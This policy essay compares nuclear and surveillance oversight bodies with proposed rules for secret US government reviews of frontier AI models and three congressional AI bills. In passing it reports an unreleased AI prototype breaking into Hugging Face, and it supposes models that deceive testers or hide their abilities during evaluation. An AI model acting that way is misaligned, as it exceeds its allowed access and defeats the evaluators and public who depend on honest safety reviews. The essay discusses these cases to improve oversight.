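Congress had already tried separating safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and also licensed them. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave civilian licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which holds public hearings, publishes inspection reports and can shut a reactor down. But the weapons plants went to a separate research agency and then, in 1977, to the Energy Department. The new regulator had no control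 over them, and they had no independent safety overseer until the 1988 law.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which investigated the NSA's telephone records programme, can read classified files on counterterrorism, interview officials and ask the Attorney General to subpoena private parties. It must publish as much as classification allows, but agencies may ignore its advice. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum. In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that removing two of them was unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold.

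JASON, a group of academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. Its members spend part of each summer on problems that agencies bring to them. In 1967 four of them studied whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They concluded that using them would achieve little and might provoke nuclear attacks on American forces. The public could not read the study until about 2003.

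The government handled a later JASON study very differently. In August 1995 it released the summary and conclusions of the classified study, which found that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. President Clinton announced the same month that he would seek a complete test ban. The scientists had the same kind of access as in the earlier study, but in 1995 their sponsor wanted the conclusion known.

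JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit three people DARPA had picked. Another Pentagon office took over the contract.

| Body | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civilian plants and their records | Most licensing and inspection files | Repairs, fines and shutdowns |
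| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Classified weapons sites and files | Unclassified findings and recommendations | Information and, with enough members, a public answer |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism files | Whatever is unclassified | Mainly access to information |
| JASON | What its sponsor provides | What its sponsor releases | Nothing |

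### Rules for a secret AI review

US officials finished a framework for reviewing AI models in August 2026 and have kept it secret. That month, the policy consultant De Mooy set out standards for judging it in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She accepts that the government may need to review powerful models before release and keep its tests classified, but wants outsiders to know the rules.

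Under De Mooy's proposal, officials would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the evidence they need, so that a developer could predict before training ended whether its model was covered. One simple screen is the amount of computing used in training. Past American rules and proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU set it at 10²⁵. A developer can know this amount in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger because more efficient methods get the same ability from less computing, and a little extra training can add dangerous skills without crossing the threshold. De Mooy would therefore combine the screen with tests of what the model can do.

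Each review would end by a fixed date with one of five outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Officials would give written reasons, and a developer could appeal to a different authority. Officials would also publish their criteria for choosing which organizations get early access. About 100 organizations had it when De Mooy wrote.

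If the deadline passed before testing was finished, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it could put a dangerous model on the market because the testers were short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in an OpenAI plan for this reason, observing that the testing agency's capacity limits how effective the check can be. A partial remedy would be to require officials to announce that they had not finished, so that customers could decide whether to wait.

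De Mooy wants officials to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided, and to announce promptly when they restrict a model. She would let officials classify technical findings, but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

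### Three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three main bills that members of Congress have proposed to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Stage | Who would test models | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
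| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff in December | Independent organizations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Evaluation and power to block a model, without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do most to help someone notice a danger. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so they could catch something like the unreleased OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises incident reports, more transparency from companies and "due process", but does not promise that the evaluators would publish their findings.

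That omission matters because government employees would write the reports. Unlike a company's own test results, these reports would belong to the government, which could classify them. Putting evaluators inside companies could therefore uncover more dangers but make it illegal to disclose some of them. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring an unclassified version of each report by a set date.

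Private verifiers would avoid part of the problem, since their findings would not automatically belong to the government. But they may be reluctant to offend the companies they examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by outside firms the companies select. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) supported "truly independent monitors" inside the companies who would evaluate and report risks. If the regulator refused a licence under a system like Schiff's and announced the refusal, that would also serve as a warning.

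The July version of FRONTIER shows how exceptions can weaken a bill's reporting rules. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), developers would have had to publish reports on each new model's abilities and risks, but could black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer could use one of those grounds to withhold almost any embarrassing test result. The bill also let state attorneys general receive incident reports, which is a useful safeguard because a federal official who wanted to bury a report would have to worry about what the states did with their copies.

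An earlier draft by the same lawmakers would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation nationwide, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups gave that protection a lower priority in a September letter to the Senate. They called mandatory independent audits part of the minimum for any law and listed whistleblower protection among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". But an auditor may miss what an employee sees every day, and the employee may be the only person who knows that the company misled the auditor. Protecting company staff would still not let a security-cleared government evaluator publish secrets.

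### Would these safeguards have worked before?

#### The radiation experiments

The 1974 split did not reveal the plutonium injections. The records went to the agency that inherited the weapons programme, and the public learned the patients' names nineteen years later. By then the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had existed for about four years, but it had not exposed the injections either. Its job was to inspect current hazards at weapons sites, and doctors had given most of the injections decades earlier in ordinary hospitals.

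Resident inspectors would have had a better chance with the Green Run. An inspector at Hanford in 1949 would probably have noticed that operators were dissolving the fuel much too soon. The inspector might not have been allowed to reveal the purpose, but could have pressed for a warning to residents. Hanford's much larger routine emissions would have been even easier to report, because they went on for years and an inspector could have reported them without knowing about any special test.

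A right to appeal classification to an outside body would have helped most in the case of the injections. In 1947 the scientists who objected to the secrecy could appeal only to the Atomic Energy Commission itself. An outside panel with power to order release could have rejected the fear of lawsuits as a reason to classify. The experiments might then have become public in the late 1940s, perhaps without names.

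De Mooy's appeal would not have done this, because she gives the right to developers, who have reason to challenge a decision to block a model but not a decision to approve it. The patients who needed someone to appeal for them in 1947 did not know they were patients. An AI review would need to give the right to someone else, such as a dissenting evaluator, who could appeal against an approval or against keeping the reasons secret.

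#### The telephone records

The Justice Department was already reporting yearly statistics when the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records, but they did not show the scale of the collection. The department reported that it had made 212 applications for business records in 2012. A handful of these covered nearly all the calls handled by certain telephone companies, but the total did not distinguish them from requests about one suspect, so a reader would have thought the programme was tiny.

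Congress improved the figures in 2015 by requiring the government to count targets and the records it collected. For 2017 the government reported 40 targets and more than 534 million call records, over three times as many records as the year before. Reporters noticed the jump in May 2018. The next month, the NSA announced that it was deleting records because it had received some it had no right to. There is no evidence that the statistics led the agency to find the problem, but this time outsiders could see something odd.

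De Mooy's proposed figures share some of the weakness of the 2012 number. "Six models reviewed, six released" would sound reassuring even if one of the models had deceived its testers. More useful figures would include how many models hid their abilities during testing and how often officials approved a release against an evaluator's advice.

Written reasons would have helped judges more than the public. If the surveillance court had needed to explain its first order in 2006, it might have noticed the objections that government lawyers had left out, but the opinion would still have been secret. The right to appeal did little, because before the leak no telephone company had challenged the legality of an order to hand over records in bulk.

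#### An overseer who may not speak

The safety board at the weapons plants can publish useful warnings because the plants' existence is publicly known. The telephone programme's very existence was secret. If the privacy board had been fully staffed in 2010, it could have read the files and told officials that the programme was illegal, but it could not have published that finding without revealing the programme. The privacy board could publish a detailed report in 2014 because Snowden had already exposed the programme and the government had declassified much of the record.

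One option is to let an overseer announce that it has sent a serious warning and that the agency has not acted, without saying what the warning concerns. Senator Wyden's 2011 warning about the Patriot Act came close to this, but his listeners had no facts they could use to argue the case, and the programme behind his warning continued for years.

A stronger rule would bar the government from keeping certain facts secret. For an AI programme, these might include its existence, the legal powers it uses and the number of serious incidents. An overseer could then connect a warning to something the public already knew. The rule would still fail if officials misled the overseer or if nobody filled its seats. A regulator in the Commerce Department could also come under the kind of informal White House supervision that PBS News described at the department's AI testing centre.

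### Can a summary help an attacker?

Security officials can reasonably object that even a short summary may reveal a weakness. If the government announces that it has restricted one company's model, foreign spies learn which model to steal. Several statements that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. For example, if officials restrict a model for its hacking ability and later clear it after a small change, attackers may work out what the testers were worried about.

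De Mooy replies that the US government has for decades published technical limits in export-control rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. In the 1990s, for example, companies could easily get permission to export common software that encrypted data with 40-bit keys, but stronger encryption faced tighter controls. Foreign governments could guess from this that the NSA was able to break 40-bit encryption. American officials accepted revealing this because exporters had to be able to read the rules to follow them.

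Companies can also design around published limits. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold a version with slower connections between chips, which put it just under the limit. The department tightened the rule a year later. An AI developer could similarly stop just short of a published threshold, so the government would need to keep updating the threshold and use some tests that developers had not seen.

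The export-control example supports publishing the rule that triggers a review, but it gives weaker support for publishing the results, because a limit on key length does not identify a flaw in anyone's system. The Los Alamos recommendation is a better precedent for publishing results. Publishing it revealed to everyone, including potential saboteurs, that a fire after an earthquake could spread plutonium beyond a weapons laboratory, and the government judged that the public could safely know this while repairs were under way. A flaw in an AI model may be easier to exploit remotely. In that case, officials could immediately announce that they had found a serious problem, warn the developers and customers who needed to act, and withhold the details until a fixed date or until the developer had repaired the model.
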